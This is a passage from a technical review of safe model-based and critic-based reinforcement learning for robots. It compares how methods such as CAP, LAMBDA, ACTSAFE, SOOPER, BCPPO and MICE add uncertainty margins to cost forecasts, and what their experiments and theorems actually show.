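Here $\hat J_c(\pi_t)$ is the cost measured in the episode just finished, $d$ is the cost budget and $\alpha$ is a step size. The margin widens when the measured cost exceeds $d$ and narrows when it falls below $d$. As long as $\kappa$ stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus $\alpha$ times the sum of $\hat J_c(\pi_t) - d$ over the episodes so far. The published settings for the robot tasks list Adam, an optimizer that rescales each step, so the sign of the gap between cost and budget probably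 matters more than its size in those tasks.

CAP's score differs between tasks. When the joint positions and speeds are known, CAP uses the largest predicted noise, as *MOPO* does. This score does not depend on how much the networks disagree. For camera images, CAP uses the variance of five networks' predictions of the next hidden state, a compressed description of the scene that the model learns. Ma and colleagues multiply this variance by a constant to bring it close to the scale of the first score. The constant is 10,000 in their text and 100,000 in their table of settings. The two robot experiments therefore test different margins, and $\kappa = 1$ is not comparable between them.

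When each step's cost is either 0 or 1, the method adds the uncertainty score, as a margin, to a network's predicted log-odds that the step incurs the cost. It assigns the step a cost of 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. A step with a 10% chance of skidding has log-odds of −2.2, so it gets a cost of 0 unless the score exceeds 2.2. Ten such steps lead to one skid on average, but the planner may predict none. The lemma that links model error to expected cost does not cover this version.

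The planner simulates several hundred random action sequences, keeps a tenth of them and draws new sequences around those. It keeps the sequences with the highest reward among those whose inflated cost is within the limit. If too few are within the limit, it keeps those with the lowest inflated cost, so the robot acts even when no plan satisfies the constraint.

### CAP's results, episode by episode

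Ma and colleagues ran their first test in random grid worlds of 64 cells, where the agent slipped in a random direction on 20% of moves. In each of 100 worlds, the agent went through 30 rounds of collecting data, refitting the model and computing a new policy. With the adaptive multiplier, no policy exceeded the cost limit in any world, and the return was 0.494, close to the 0.50 achieved with no penalty. On average, 0.7 of the 30 policies per world exceeded the limit with a fixed multiplier of 0.1, 6.0 with a multiplier of 0.01, and 10.2 with no penalty.

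With the fixed multipliers, the cost averaged over the 100 worlds was below the limit from the second round on, but violations kept accumulating. The same $\kappa$ was too small in some worlds and too large in others, which the average did not show.

The result is better evidence for the adaptive rule than for the theorem Ma and colleagues take it to support, because the penalty in these runs was $\kappa/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$, with $\kappa$ starting at 10 and halved until the planner found a solution. The count of zero violations also fits poorly with the appendix, where Ma and colleagues say that CAP earned more on average in the first round than the best policy that respects the limit because its policy broke the limit. The count presumably leaves out that round.

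The deep reinforcement learning experiments used two simulated tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps. In HalfCheetah, a running robot's cost is its speed, and the cost limit is 152, half of what an unconstrained expert reaches. In Car-Racing, the agent steers from images and incurs a cost of 1 for each step on which a wheel skids, with a limit of 0. The two comparison methods, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, learn a policy without a dynamics model. PPO-Lagrangian penalizes cost with an adjustable weight, and FOCOPS projects each policy update back towards the constraint. CAP trained for 100 episodes on HalfCheetah and 200 on Car-Racing, while the other two methods trained for 1,000 on each.

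| Method | HalfCheetah: violating episodes | HalfCheetah: final return | Car-Racing: violating episodes | Car-Racing: final return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP, adaptive κ | 1.7 of 100 (1.7%) | 1,456 | 93.3 of 200 (47%) | 21.7 |
| CAP, κ = 1 | 0 of 100 (0%) | 1,093 | 30.3 of 200 (15%) | 6.2 |
| CAP, κ = 0.1 | 70 of 100 (70%) | 1,774 | 149 of 200 (75%) | 35.4 |
| CAP, κ = 0 | 80 of 100 (80%) | 1,588 | 184 of 200 (92%) | 26.9 |
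| PPO-Lagrangian | 108 of 1,000 (11%) | 1,437 | 101.3 of 1,000 (10%) | −3.2 |
| FOCOPS | 202.8 of 1,000 (20%) | 1,591 | 581 of 1,000 (58%) | 23.4 |

On HalfCheetah, CAP had 1.7 violations against 108 and 202.8 for the other methods, or about 60 to 120 times fewer. Its violation rate per episode was about 6 to 12 times lower. The raw count includes every violation before a method reaches a policy of roughly this quality, so it matters to someone who has to repair the robot. The rate is better for judging how well the margin works while the robot is running, but it depends on when it is measured. Neither of the other methods had a violating episode in its first 100, because they had not yet learned to run fast enough to break the limit.

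CAP's final cost on HalfCheetah was 144.3, just inside the limit. On Car-Racing its final cost was 0.4, above the limit of 0. PPO-Lagrangian reached a cost of 0 on that task by learning to stand still, and all its violations came in the first 200 episodes.

The rows with a fixed multiplier separate the effect of the margin from that of the feedback. Without the margin, most episodes broke the limit. A fixed multiplier of 1 gave fewer violations than the adaptive one on both tasks, but its return was 25% lower on HalfCheetah and 71% lower on Car-Racing. Ma and colleagues reasonably conclude that no fixed value balances return and safety as well as the adaptive multiplier, but on these tasks the feedback increased both return and violations. This follows from its design, which narrows the margin whenever the cost is under budget.

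### What feedback on average cost leaves open

The update rule can hold average cost near the budget even if the score is a poor guide to model error. Each update raises $\kappa$ by at least $\alpha$ times that episode's overspending (a negative number if the episode was under budget). Adding up $T$ updates and dividing by $\alpha T$ gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t}\big(\hat J_c(\pi_t)-d\big)\;\le\;\frac{\kappa_T-\kappa_0}{\alpha T}.$$

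The left side is the average amount by which an episode's cost exceeds the budget. If $\kappa$ stays bounded, the right side shrinks to zero as training continues, so the long-run average cost is at or below the budget.

The score $u$ does not appear in this inequality. One could set $u = 1$ everywhere, which would lower the budget by a constant that the feedback sets. The score only has to let the planner reduce the true cost as $\kappa$ rises, so that $\kappa$ does not grow without bound. This is easy on HalfCheetah, where the cost is the robot's speed and any penalty that grows with speed is enough. Meeting the budget on average is therefore weak evidence that the score is high where the model is wrong.

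Forecast errors can cancel over a trip. Suppose a warehouse robot has a budget of 0.1 collisions per trip, and its usual trip crosses an aisle and then a loading bay. In the aisle the forecast, margin included, is 0.07 and the true expected cost is 0.02. In the bay the forecast is 0.03 and the true cost is 0.08. Both totals are 0.10, so the feedback leaves $\kappa$ unchanged even though the margin in the bay is too small by 0.05. When a new task requires two passes through the bay and none through the aisle, the forecast is 0.06 and the planner accepts the route, although its true cost is 0.16. The feedback will widen the margin only after the extra collisions have happened, and it will widen it in the aisle too.

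Rare events also make the signal noisy. On a single trip, this robot's measured cost is usually 0 or 1. At exactly the budgeted rate, $\kappa$ falls by $0.1\alpha$ on nine trips out of ten and rises by $0.9\alpha$ on the tenth. Thirty trips in a row are all clean about 4% of the time at that rate. Such a run lowers $\kappa$ by $3\alpha$ and thins the margin, although the model may be no better than before.

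### The worst of five sampled models

LAMBDA takes the highest cost predicted by five models from its SWAG posterior, so it has no multiplier to tune. As et al. assume that the true dynamics lie in the posterior's support, but they offer this approach as a design principle and prove no safety guarantee. SWAG normally estimates the posterior from weights late in training on fixed data. Because a robot's data keep changing, LAMBDA instead uses a decaying average that favours recent weights. The posterior's width can then also reflect how quickly new data are changing the weights.

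LAMBDA starts from states that the robot has visited. From each one, the five models simulate 15 steps under the current policy, and a trained network estimates the cost of all later steps. LAMBDA keeps the highest of the five cost estimates for each starting state, then averages these over the states. This is more cautious than finding the single worst model for the policy. Suppose one model predicts costs of 10 and 30 from two starting states and another predicts 30 and 10. Each model's average is 20, but LAMBDA's estimate is 30 because it uses the higher prediction for each state.

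LAMBDA also keeps the highest of the five models' reward estimates, which As and colleagues do to encourage exploration. This has a side effect on safety, because disagreement about reward draws the policy toward a region while disagreement about cost pushes it away. If the models disagree about reward in a region but agree on a cost that is too low, the policy is drawn there without any cost disagreement to deter it.

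To enforce the constraint, LAMBDA penalizes predicted cost above the budget and increases the penalty for as long as the prediction is over. This rule does not use measured cost, so if all five models are too optimistic, new data can correct them, but nothing widens the margin directly the way CAP's feedback would. LAMBDA also still needs some tuning by results. As and colleagues recommend adjusting the discount factor for future cost on new tasks to improve constraint satisfaction.

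The LAMBDA experiments used six tasks from Safety-Gym, a suite of simulated robots that must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding obstacles. The robot saw only camera images, and its budget was 25 units of cost per episode of 1,000 steps. At the end of training, LAMBDA met the budget on all six tasks, with average costs over ten evaluation episodes between 9.1 and 23.1. Of the three comparison methods, CPO exceeded the budget on every task, although it limits each policy update to keep the estimated cost within the budget. TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on three tasks and the closely related PPO-Lagrangian on two.

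LAMBDA also had the highest average return, 1.53 times that of an unconstrained agent, compared with 0.70 times for CPO. That lead comes from one task, the four-legged robot, where LAMBDA scored 5.4 and the other methods scored below zero. On the other five tasks, CPO averaged 0.98 and LAMBDA 0.75, although CPO was over budget on each.

LAMBDA's safety record during training is much less favourable. As and colleagues report the total cost accumulated during training divided by the number of steps. For LAMBDA this averages 0.036 per step, or 36 per episode, against a budget of 25. The rate was above budget on five of the six tasks. The sixth was box pushing, which the robot failed to learn because the box hid the goal from its camera. Relative to the unconstrained agent, LAMBDA's training cost was 0.47, against 0.40 for TRPO-Lagrangian, 0.41 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.64 for CPO. The pessimistic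 forecast therefore did not make training safer than it was with the two Lagrangian methods, which use no dynamics model and no uncertainty estimate. As and colleagues list safety during learning as an open problem.

Some unsafe steps are unavoidable, since a robot with no data has to learn what a collision is. Depending on the task, LAMBDA uses between a fiftieth and a fifth as much data as the standard benchmark runs of the other methods, so its total number of unsafe steps may still be far lower.

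As and colleagues tested the value of the worst-case forecast by comparing LAMBDA with a version that averages over the five models. The averaging version found policies that were less safe and earned less reward, and it failed on the button-pressing task. This suggests that taking extremes helps, but averaging removed both the optimism about reward and the pessimism about cost, so the experiment does not show how much safety comes from the pessimism alone. Another version, without the constraint, earned returns similar to LAMBDA's on most tasks, so the constraint reduced reward only slightly on those tasks.

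### Tubes around an ensemble's predictions

Robust predictive control keeps a robot away from walls by planning inside a tube wide enough for every error within a known limit. Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, build such tubes from five small neural networks. They aim to keep the state within fixed limits, such as a maximum angle for a drone, at every step, which is stricter than meeting a cost budget.

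The method filters a learning policy's actions before they reach the robot. At each step, the policy proposes an action, and a solver looks for the closest action that starts a safe plan of a few steps. The robot takes that action, which is the proposed one if it is already safe. To check a plan, each of the five networks predicts a tube of states. All five tubes must stay inside the limits and end in a terminal set, a region from which the robot can stay safe.

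A network predicts a mean next state and a variance. In one dimension, the half-width $r_k$ of its tube after $k$ steps follows

$$r_{k+1} = |F|\,r_k + s,$$

where $s$ is the predicted standard deviation and $F$ is the fraction of an existing deviation that remains after the feedback correction. With $F = 0.5$ and $s = 0.1$ m, the half-width grows from 0.1 m towards 0.2 m. The earlier example of the robot that strays at most 0.2 m from its plan used the same recursion, but there 0.1 m was the largest possible error. Here it is one standard deviation, and a Gaussian error exceeds that on 32% of steps.

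The tube becomes safer further ahead, because it adds up standard deviations while independent errors partly cancel. In this example the true deviation settles at a standard deviation of about 0.115 m. A tube of 0.2 m then contains it 92% of the time, if the network's variance is right and the errors are independent. In several dimensions it is harder to stay inside the tube. The drone's state has 12 components, and a Gaussian draw falls inside its own one-standard-deviation ellipsoid about once in 70,000 times. (The limits themselves matter only in a few directions, so this does not translate directly into violations.)

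In this method, an action is "certified" when the solver has found a plan for which all five tubes satisfy the constraints. To extend this result from the five networks to the robot, Gronauer and colleagues assume that the true trajectory always lies inside at least one tube or between the tubes. They call this assumption very strong, because a model is a good approximation only where there are data. Their safety claim then follows by induction. A backup controller is safe at the start. Whenever the solver succeeds, it also returns a sequence of corrections that leads back to the terminal set, and if the next attempt fails, the robot can follow the rest of that sequence.

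The terminal set also depends on the networks. Gronauer and colleagues estimate it as the convex hull of past states at which the solver found a plan. The hull includes every point between those states, whether or not a plan exists there. They use the hull from several training rounds earlier to guard against exploitation of model errors.

They tested the method on a pendulum, a cart that balances a pole, a two-joint arm and a drone, after collecting 8,000 samples with a simple safe controller. It had far fewer violations than five other methods overall, though one of them came close on the drone. Violations fell by roughly another factor of ten when each network only had to correct a rough physical model whose parameters were wrong by 20%, reaching zero on the pendulum and almost zero on the drone. The tubes were built the same way with and without the physical model, so the improvement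 suggests that much of the error fell outside the tubes when there was no physical model.

On the pendulum, larger ensembles gave fewer violations on average across 54 configurations. The extra networks may have detected errors, or violations may have fallen only because five constraints are more restrictive than one. Gronauer and colleagues note that conservatism grows with ensemble size.

Under most settings, the solver failed on no more than 2% of time steps, but on the arm it failed on up to about 39%. After several failures in a row, the method replaces the hard limits with penalties, and the robot then moves without any certificate. With five networks of 20 units per hidden layer, the solver was also too slow for a robot controlled 50 times a second. Each solution took between 0.6 and 0.9 seconds, and such a robot needs one every 0.02 seconds.

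### Adding disagreement to the cost of each step

ACTSAFE explores until its model is good enough to pursue the reward. Its safety theorem, which covers Gaussian processes, also gives the number of exploration episodes needed to find a nearly optimal policy. That number grows at least with the sixth power of the episode length, a factor of $10^{18}$ for episodes of 1,000 steps. In the experiments, As and colleagues set the length of the exploration phase themselves.

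Even with a Gaussian process, the software uses sampled trajectories instead of the theorem's tube. It simulates several trajectories for each plan, drawing every next state at random from the process's prediction, and takes the one with the highest cost as the worst case. This is less cautious than a tube in which all errors can point the same way, because random errors at each step partly cancel over a trajectory. The method still incurred no cost during ten episodes of learning on a pendulum with a speed limit and a cart with a position limit. Costs did occur with OPAX, an exploration algorithm without safety constraints, and with a version of the method that planned on the mean prediction alone, without pessimism, though pessimism lowered the final reward.

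This is the cleanest test of a margin among these methods because the two versions it compares differ only in their pessimism. However, it covers only two low-dimensional tasks and uses a Gaussian process whose prior suits smooth physics.

For camera images, the formulation asks for the highest cost that any member of an ensemble predicts, but the implementation approximates this by adding a penalty to the cost at every step:

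$$\sum_t \gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\,\lVert\sigma(s_t,a_t)\rVert\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how much the members disagree about the next state, and the simulation picks a member at random at each step. The effects of the random picks cancel as before, but the penalty accumulates along the trip because it is positive at every step. As and colleagues point out that some value of $\lambda$ makes this sum an upper limit on the cost, and they treat $\lambda$ as a setting to tune.

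On three Safety-Gym tasks, after the initial 200,000 steps of data collection, ACTSAFE had much lower costs than LAMBDA and CPO and earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. The comparison with LAMBDA does not isolate the effect of the margin, because ACTSAFE also uses a different policy optimizer. Its optimizer adds a term that grows without limit as the forecast cost approaches the budget, which keeps the policy strictly inside the constraint. When As and colleagues replaced this optimizer with LAMBDA's and kept the rest of ACTSAFE, the agent no longer stayed within budget throughout learning. A margin on the forecast helps only if the policy satisfies the tightened constraint during training, which here depended on the optimizer.

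In another experiment, an agent learned for 300,000 steps in one version of a navigation task and then moved to a version with different motor gearing and floor damping. Agents using pessimism and the new optimizer always made the move safely, though sometimes at a loss of reward, while without them the move was sometimes unsafe. The members of an ensemble trained on the old dynamics would not necessarily disagree about the new ones, so the protection during the switch probably came from a margin larger than the old dynamics required. Disagreement could help only after the agent collected data from the new version.

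### Handing over to a known safe policy

The methods so far ask the learned policy to be safe under a pessimistic forecast. SOOPER, the method that Wendl and colleagues ran on the robot car, makes the forecast about a different policy, a cautious one that the designer already has from a simulator or from recorded data. At every step the robot computes

$$\Phi = \underbrace{\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^\tau c(s_\tau,a_\tau)}_{\text{cost so far}} \;+\; \gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t).$$

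The term $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is the predicted cost of taking the learned policy's proposed action once and then following the cautious policy, with a penalty for model uncertainty at each step. If $\Phi$ is below the budget, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise it follows the cautious policy.

Suppose the budget is 25 and discounting is negligible. The robot has spent 10, and it forecasts that taking one more step of its own and then following the cautious policy will use another 12. The total would be 22, so it takes the step. Later it has spent 14 and the forecast is still 12, so the total would be 26 and the cautious policy takes over. The rule works because every accepted action leaves enough of the budget for the cautious policy to finish the trip. If the first proposed action fails the test, the cautious policy runs from the start, and by assumption it stays within budget.

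Apart from one step, the model therefore only has to predict the cautious policy's cost accurately. That policy is fixed throughout learning, so optimizing for reward cannot change it to exploit the model's errors. Optimization can still change where the cautious policy takes over. The learned policy visits states the cautious one would avoid, so the model must predict the cautious policy's cost from those states, and there may be little data on how it performs there.

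Wendl and colleagues also change how the learned policy is trained. In simulation, an episode ends as soon as the rule would switch to the cautious policy, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the cautious policy would collect from then on. Training therefore favors avoiding the switch whenever the learned policy could collect more reward by staying in control. This removes the constraint from the optimization, so standard methods apply.

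SOOPER's safety theorem requires a well-calibrated model and a cautious policy whose expected cost, in every state, is no higher than that of the best policy that satisfies the constraint. The second requirement is strong. A controller that drives slowly around a course may meet it on its usual path but fail it when taking over at high speed next to an obstacle.

The size of the theorem's penalty also affects the rule. In the earlier example, with a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty was $297\beta$ times the model's uncertainty, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. With $\beta = 1$ and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, an uncertainty of 0.001 at every step adds about 297 to the forecast, although the largest possible discounted cost is 100. For the penalty alone to stay under a budget of 25, the uncertainty along the cautious policy's path would have to average less than 0.0001,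 a thousandth of the noise. With a larger uncertainty, the cautious policy would stay in control from the first step.

Wendl and colleagues report that SOOPER clearly outperformed other safe exploration methods in both safety and reward, on Safety-Gym and on a second suite of simulated control tasks. They started it from cautious policies trained on recorded data or in simulators. The handover rule can produce such a result even with a mediocre margin, because a good cautious policy limits the harm wherever the forecast triggers it in time. Measuring how much the margin contributes requires running the same rule with the uncertainty penalty set to zero. The forecast $Q$ is also learned, and a penalty on the dynamics model's disagreement does not measure the error that comes from fitting $Q$.

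## Margins added to learned cost critics

SOOPER decides when to hand over control using a cost critic, a network that predicts the total future cost of taking an action in a state. Many safe reinforcement learning methods use such a critic without a dynamics model. The critic's single output then has to account for every step until the end of the episode, and the margin added to it has to cover the errors from all of those steps.

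### How a critic learns from its own predictions

Designers could train a critic on the costs measured during the robot's completed trips, using the discounted cost from each state onwards as that state's training target. These Monte Carlo targets are correct on average for the policy that made the trip, but they vary a lot because only some trips include a collision. They also go out of date when the policy changes.

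Most deep methods use the critic's own predictions instead. After a step from $s$ to $s'$, the target for the critic $Q$ is

$$y = c(s,a) + \gamma\, Q(s',a'),$$

where $a'$ is the action that the current policy would take in $s'$. The prediction at $s'$ stands in for the rest of the trip, so the agent can learn from every step without waiting for the end. Researchers call this bootstrapping.

Suppose a warehouse robot crosses a junction without a collision, and its critic predicts a future cost of 0.05 from the aisle beyond. Ignoring discounting, the critic's training target for the junction is then also 0.05. If the aisle's true future cost is 0.12, that target is 0.07 too low, and with more training the targets for the places that lead to the junction become too low as well. The critic can match all of these targets closely and still be wrong about the whole route. The correction starts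 only when the robot collides in the aisle, and it takes many updates to reach the earlier states.

### Why the forecasts fall below the truth

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, attribute many constraint violations during training to critics that underestimate cost. This bias appears even if the critic's errors average zero, because a policy trained to keep predicted cost low tends to pick the actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

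Suppose the robot can choose among five actions, each with a true future cost of 25, and the critic's predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest of the five predictions is on average 0.116 below the true cost. If the target uses that prediction, the bias passes to the previous state, where choosing the lowest prediction adds another 0.116. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and new errors of this size at every state, the bias settles at 0.116 × 0.99/0.01, or about 11.5. The critic then predicts a cost of about 13.5 instead of 25, although the standard deviation of each error is only 0.4% of the true cost.

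Always choosing the action with the lowest predicted cost is an extreme case, since a constrained method minimises cost only while its cost is over budget. Most deep methods also take no explicit minimum, and instead use small gradient steps to move a policy network toward actions with lower predicted cost. For this case, Gao and colleagues adapt an argument from TD3, a method for maximising reward. It compares the policy updated using the critic with a hypothetical policy updated using the true costs. If the critic does not overestimate the hypothetical policy's cost on average, then for a small enough step it does not overestimate the actual policy's cost either, and will usually underestimate it.

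They also measured the bias for CPO and a Lagrangian method by comparing the critics' predictions with the average cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. Both critics' predictions stayed below the true cost during training. Neither method takes a minimum when estimating the current policy's cost, so part of the gap may have another source, such as a critic that lags behind a changing policy.

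When an agent overestimates a reward, it tries the action, gets less than predicted and corrects the estimate. It corrects an underestimated cost in the same way, but only after an unsafe event, such as a robot colliding with something.

### Building a margin from several critics

To counter the bias, designers train $M$ critics with different initial weights and combine their predictions. Suppose four critics predict future costs of 18, 20, 22 and 24 for one action, and the robot has 23 left in its budget. The mean $\mu$ is 21, so a rule based only on the mean would allow the action. The standard deviation $\sigma$ is about 2.2.

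One remedy replaces the forecast with $\mu + \kappa\sigma$. With $\kappa = 1$ this gives 23.2, and the robot rejects the action. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) describes a method called USPC that forms its cost estimate this way from the mean and spread of an ensemble. A second remedy uses the largest prediction, 24, and needs no multiplier. *BCPPO* itself leaves the forecast unchanged and gives the policy a separate penalty proportional to $\sigma$. For a given $\sigma$, this penalty is the same whether the critics predict about 21 or about 210.

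The size of the margin also depends on where the designer adds it. If the robot uses $\mu + \kappa\sigma$ only to choose actions, a spread of 0.1 with $\kappa = 1$ adds 0.1 to the predicted cost. If the training target also uses $\mu + \kappa\sigma$ at the next state, each state's margin also includes the discounted margins of later states. With the same spread everywhere and $\gamma = 0.99$, the margin grows to 10. A $\kappa$ tuned for one arrangement can therefore be off by a factor of up to 100 in the other.

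In the example with five equally costly actions, adding 0.116 inside every target would cancel the downward bias. That corresponds to $\kappa = 1.16$ if the spread between the critics is 0.1, the same as the size of their errors.

### Shared and independent targets

How much the critics' estimates spread depends on how the critics get their targets. *Why so pessimistic?* studies this for agents that learn from a fixed data set and choose actions using a cautious, low estimate of reward. Its method, MSG, updates each critic independently. Using the theory of infinitely wide networks, the paper shows that the quality of the uncertainty estimate depends crucially on how the ensemble is trained, because of bootstrapping.

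Suppose that at every state each of five critics misses its target by a random amount with standard deviation 0.1, independently of the other critics and of its own errors at other states. With independent targets, each critic bootstraps from its own prediction at the next state, so its errors accumulate. With a discount factor of 0.99, the accumulated error over a long trajectory has a standard deviation of $0.1/\sqrt{1-0.99^2}$, about 0.71. The critics' predictions therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.71, while their average is typically off by about $0.71/\sqrt5 = 0.32$. A margin of one standard deviation of the critics' predictions more than covers that error.

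Now suppose all five train on one shared target, built from their average prediction at the next state. The average is still off by about 0.32, but all five share the error from later states and differ only in the latest miss. Their spread is therefore 0.1, about a third of the error. Using the maximum or minimum of the five as the shared target also keeps the error from later states out of the spread.

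When each critic is trained on its own target, the spread among the critics grows with the errors each one accumulates separately, but not with the errors they share because they learn from the same trips.

*Why so pessimistic?* reports that MSG with full ensembles far outperformed well-tuned earlier methods on a hard set of maze tasks. Some more efficient approximations to the ensemble also outperformed those methods but were less robust than full ensembles. These tasks have a reward but no cost budget, so they test the uncertainty estimate but not a safety margin.

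### The largest of four critics as a safety filter

A cost critic can also check actions after training. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, add a filter to a policy that adapts to a new task by reading its own history, without changing its network weights. Before each action, the filter compares the largest of four critics' cost predictions with the remaining budget. If the prediction exceeds the budget, the filter multiplies the action's weight by $e^{-x}$, where $x$ is the excess on the critics' scale.

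The filter therefore makes overspending less likely but doesn't rule it out. If seven of eight candidate actions overspend by 2, each has a weight of 0.14 and the eighth has a weight of 1. The robot then picks an overspending action 49% of the time. Kwon and colleagues also tested a version that discards overspending actions, and it performed similarly in most environments. They prefer the softer rule because a small critic error can change which side of a hard threshold an action falls on.

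The published procedure also multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the task, before comparing it with the largest of the four predictions. With 20 left and a factor of 1.5, the limit becomes 30. The largest of four predictions lies about one standard deviation above their mean, so the filter is stricter than comparing the mean with 20 only if the standard deviation exceeds about 10.

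The paper's theorem covers a version without this factor. In that version, the gap between the budget and the predicted cost at the next step is at least the current gap minus two errors. The first is the amount by which the critic's prediction falls short of the cost just incurred plus its own prediction for the next state. The second is the error of a learned dynamics model, scaled by how sharply the critic changes between nearby states. The theorem does not bound either error, and Kwon and colleagues call the maximum a heuristic for reducing the first.

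To check this, they measured in each environment how often the prediction was at least the cost incurred plus the discounted prediction for the next state, and how far it fell short on average. The shortfalls are on the critics' own scale, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Environment | Steps that pass, mean of critics | Steps that pass, largest critic | Shortfall, mean of critics | Shortfall, largest critic |
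|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | 66.7% | 72.2% | 169 | 67.2 |
| SafeDarkMujoco, Point | 93.2% | 89.8% | 0.053 | 0.248 |
| SafeDarkMujoco, Car | 78.6% | 89.8% | 11.0 | 0.104 |
| SafeVelocity, HalfCheetah | 72.8% | 70.5% | 0.257 | 0.386 |
| SafeVelocity, Ant | 88.6% | 89.9% | 1.09 | 0.72 |

The maximum helped in three environments and hurt in two. It can hurt because it raises the predictions for both the current and next states, so the shortfall grows where the critics disagree more about the next state. Even with the maximum, 10% to 30% of steps failed the check.

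Only the first three of the five environments are out of distribution, although the captions describe all five that way. In these three, the training tasks had hazards and goals mostly near the centre of the map, and the test tasks had them near the edges. The maximum helped in two of the three. The two SafeVelocity environments use new target speeds from the same range as in training. A prediction that is too low can also pass the check if the next one is too low as well, so passing is weaker evidence than it may seem.

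The filter as a whole did better than the diagnostics suggest. In SafeDarkRoom it cut the average cost from 1.66 to 0.87 and raised the return from 0.62 to 0.90, compared with the same kind of policy without the filter. With Ant it cut the cost from 1.34 to 0.34 and also raised the return. With HalfCheetah it cut the cost from 1.84 to 0.35, but the return fell by 39%. In the two SafeDarkMujoco environments, the filtered robot incurred more cost than the unfiltered one at first, and less from the second or third episode on. The comparison tests the whole filter and the modules trained for it, so it does not isolate the effect of the maximum.

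### A penalty on disagreement alone

Hou and colleagues' BCPPO uses five critics with separate initial weights, each trained on a random 80% of the samples at every update. However, all five train on the same target, which comes from a separate network. Any error in that network's prediction for the next state reaches all five critics and does not show up in the spread of their predictions. Across 21 saved ensembles, the average correlation between two critics' predictions was 0.917.

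BCPPO derives its penalty from Louis Bachelier's 1900 option-pricing formula, which gives the expected amount by which a Gaussian quantity exceeds a threshold. Because the threshold moves with the mean and spread of the critics' estimates, the formula reduces to a constant times the spread. The constant is 0.0145 by default, and a further weight of 0.15 makes the penalty about 0.002 times the spread. BCPPO adds this penalty to its estimate of how much more cost an action incurs than the usual action in that state.

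The penalty has an effect only while the method puts a positive weight on cost, and a controller raises that weight when the measured average cost exceeds the budget. The weight was positive in 14% of logged updates overall and in 0.1% on the Ant task. For most of training, neither the predicted cost nor the disagreement affected the policy's updates.

In 175 training runs on five tasks, none of six other methods had both a higher average return and a lower cost in the worst episodes than BCPPO. It is unclear how much of this the spread penalty explains. When Hou and colleagues removed it, return and worst-case cost both fell on a button-pressing task (the cost from 0.414 to 0.356) and both rose on a pushing task (the cost from 0.515 to 0.550). A version with a penalty 69 times stronger had lower average and worst-case costs on both tasks, so the default multiplier may be too small.

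Hou and colleagues write that agreement "can reflect shared bias" and that disagreement can come from harmless instability in training. They do not treat the penalty as a probability of a costly event or a bound on error, and they claim no safety guarantee for it.

Their own measurements support this. On 223,607 steps from 15 trained policies, they compared the critics' spread with the error in the predicted future cost. The rank correlation averaged −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.10). The spread also did no better than chance at identifying the worst tenth of the errors. It was better at flagging steps where the cost spiked, but only seven policies had such steps.

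Hou and colleagues then tested whether missing data raises the spread. They kept the 15 policies fixed and trained new critics after removing all data from one region of states. As a control, they trained others on the same amount of data drawn at random. They scored how well the spread separated the missing region from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing the region raised the score from 0.585 to 0.753 under one definition of the region and from 0.571 to 0.670 under another.

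The spread therefore responded to missing data, but it hardly became a better guide to error. Its rank correlation with the error rose by 0.003 for the first definition and by 0.051 for the second. When Hou and colleagues trained the critics on measured costs instead of the shared target, the correlation rose by 0.128 for the first definition. They conclude that bias in the shared target can weaken the correlation between disagreement and error. The results for the second definition do not support this conclusion, since the gain with measured costs was only 0.030.

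### Raising the forecast near remembered accidents

MICE, the method that Gao and colleagues propose against underestimation, uses no ensemble. It stores states in which the robot has paid a cost, in a compressed form, and adds an extra cost to each new state according to its resemblance to them:

$$c^I = \sqrt{\sum_{i} \frac{\xi}{\ell_i^2 + \xi}}\,, \qquad \xi = 0.001.$$

The sum runs over the ten nearest remembered states, and $\ell_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th. A state identical to all ten gets an extra cost of 3.2, before the method normalises it. The extra cost falls to 0.95 at a distance of 0.1 from each, and to 0.1 at a distance of 1.

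This count makes the extra cost in MICE largest near hazards the robot has already encountered, whereas CAP's count-based penalty is largest where the robot has never been. MICE therefore corrects forecasts near known hazards but adds almost no extra cost near unknown ones.

A factor $\beta$ scales the extra cost. MICE raises $\beta$ when the critic's prediction is below the cost measured on recent trajectories and lowers it when the prediction is above. The update rule also multiplies $\beta$ by $\gamma^n$ at the $n$-th update, which Gao and colleagues include to make the critic converge. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\gamma^n$ falls below 0.01 after about 460 updates. Under this formula, the correction fades out even if the critic still underestimates the cost. The convergence proof covers only finite problems in which the values are stored in a table.

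On four navigation tasks, MICE reduced violations during training, with returns similar to or better than those of four other methods. On four running tasks, it stayed within the constraint throughout training. It satisfied the constraint there as well as Saute and Simmer, two of the other methods, which aim for zero violations, and it earned higher returns. Its predictions stayed much closer to the measured costs. The most informative test replaced the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. All three constants gave a lower return, and 5 gave more violations than 3. A constant raises the predicted cost everywhere, so it does not steer the robot away from any particular place.

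### Safer policies leave fewer examples of harm

The memory in MICE holds unsafe states that the previous policy visited, so a policy that rarely collides adds few states to it. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, argue that this problem is general and call it the safety paradox. Their critic predicts $F(x) = \mathbb E[\gamma^N]$, where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation from state $x$. $F(x)$ is 1 if the robot is already violating the constraint and 0 if it never will.

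They bound the error of estimating $F$ from $K$ simulated trips. If $N$ has mean $\mu_N$ and standard deviation $\sigma_N$, the expected relative error is at most

$$\frac{|\ln\gamma|\,\sigma_N}{\sqrt K} + \frac{(\ln\gamma)^2\,\sigma_N^2}{\gamma^{\mu_N}}.$$

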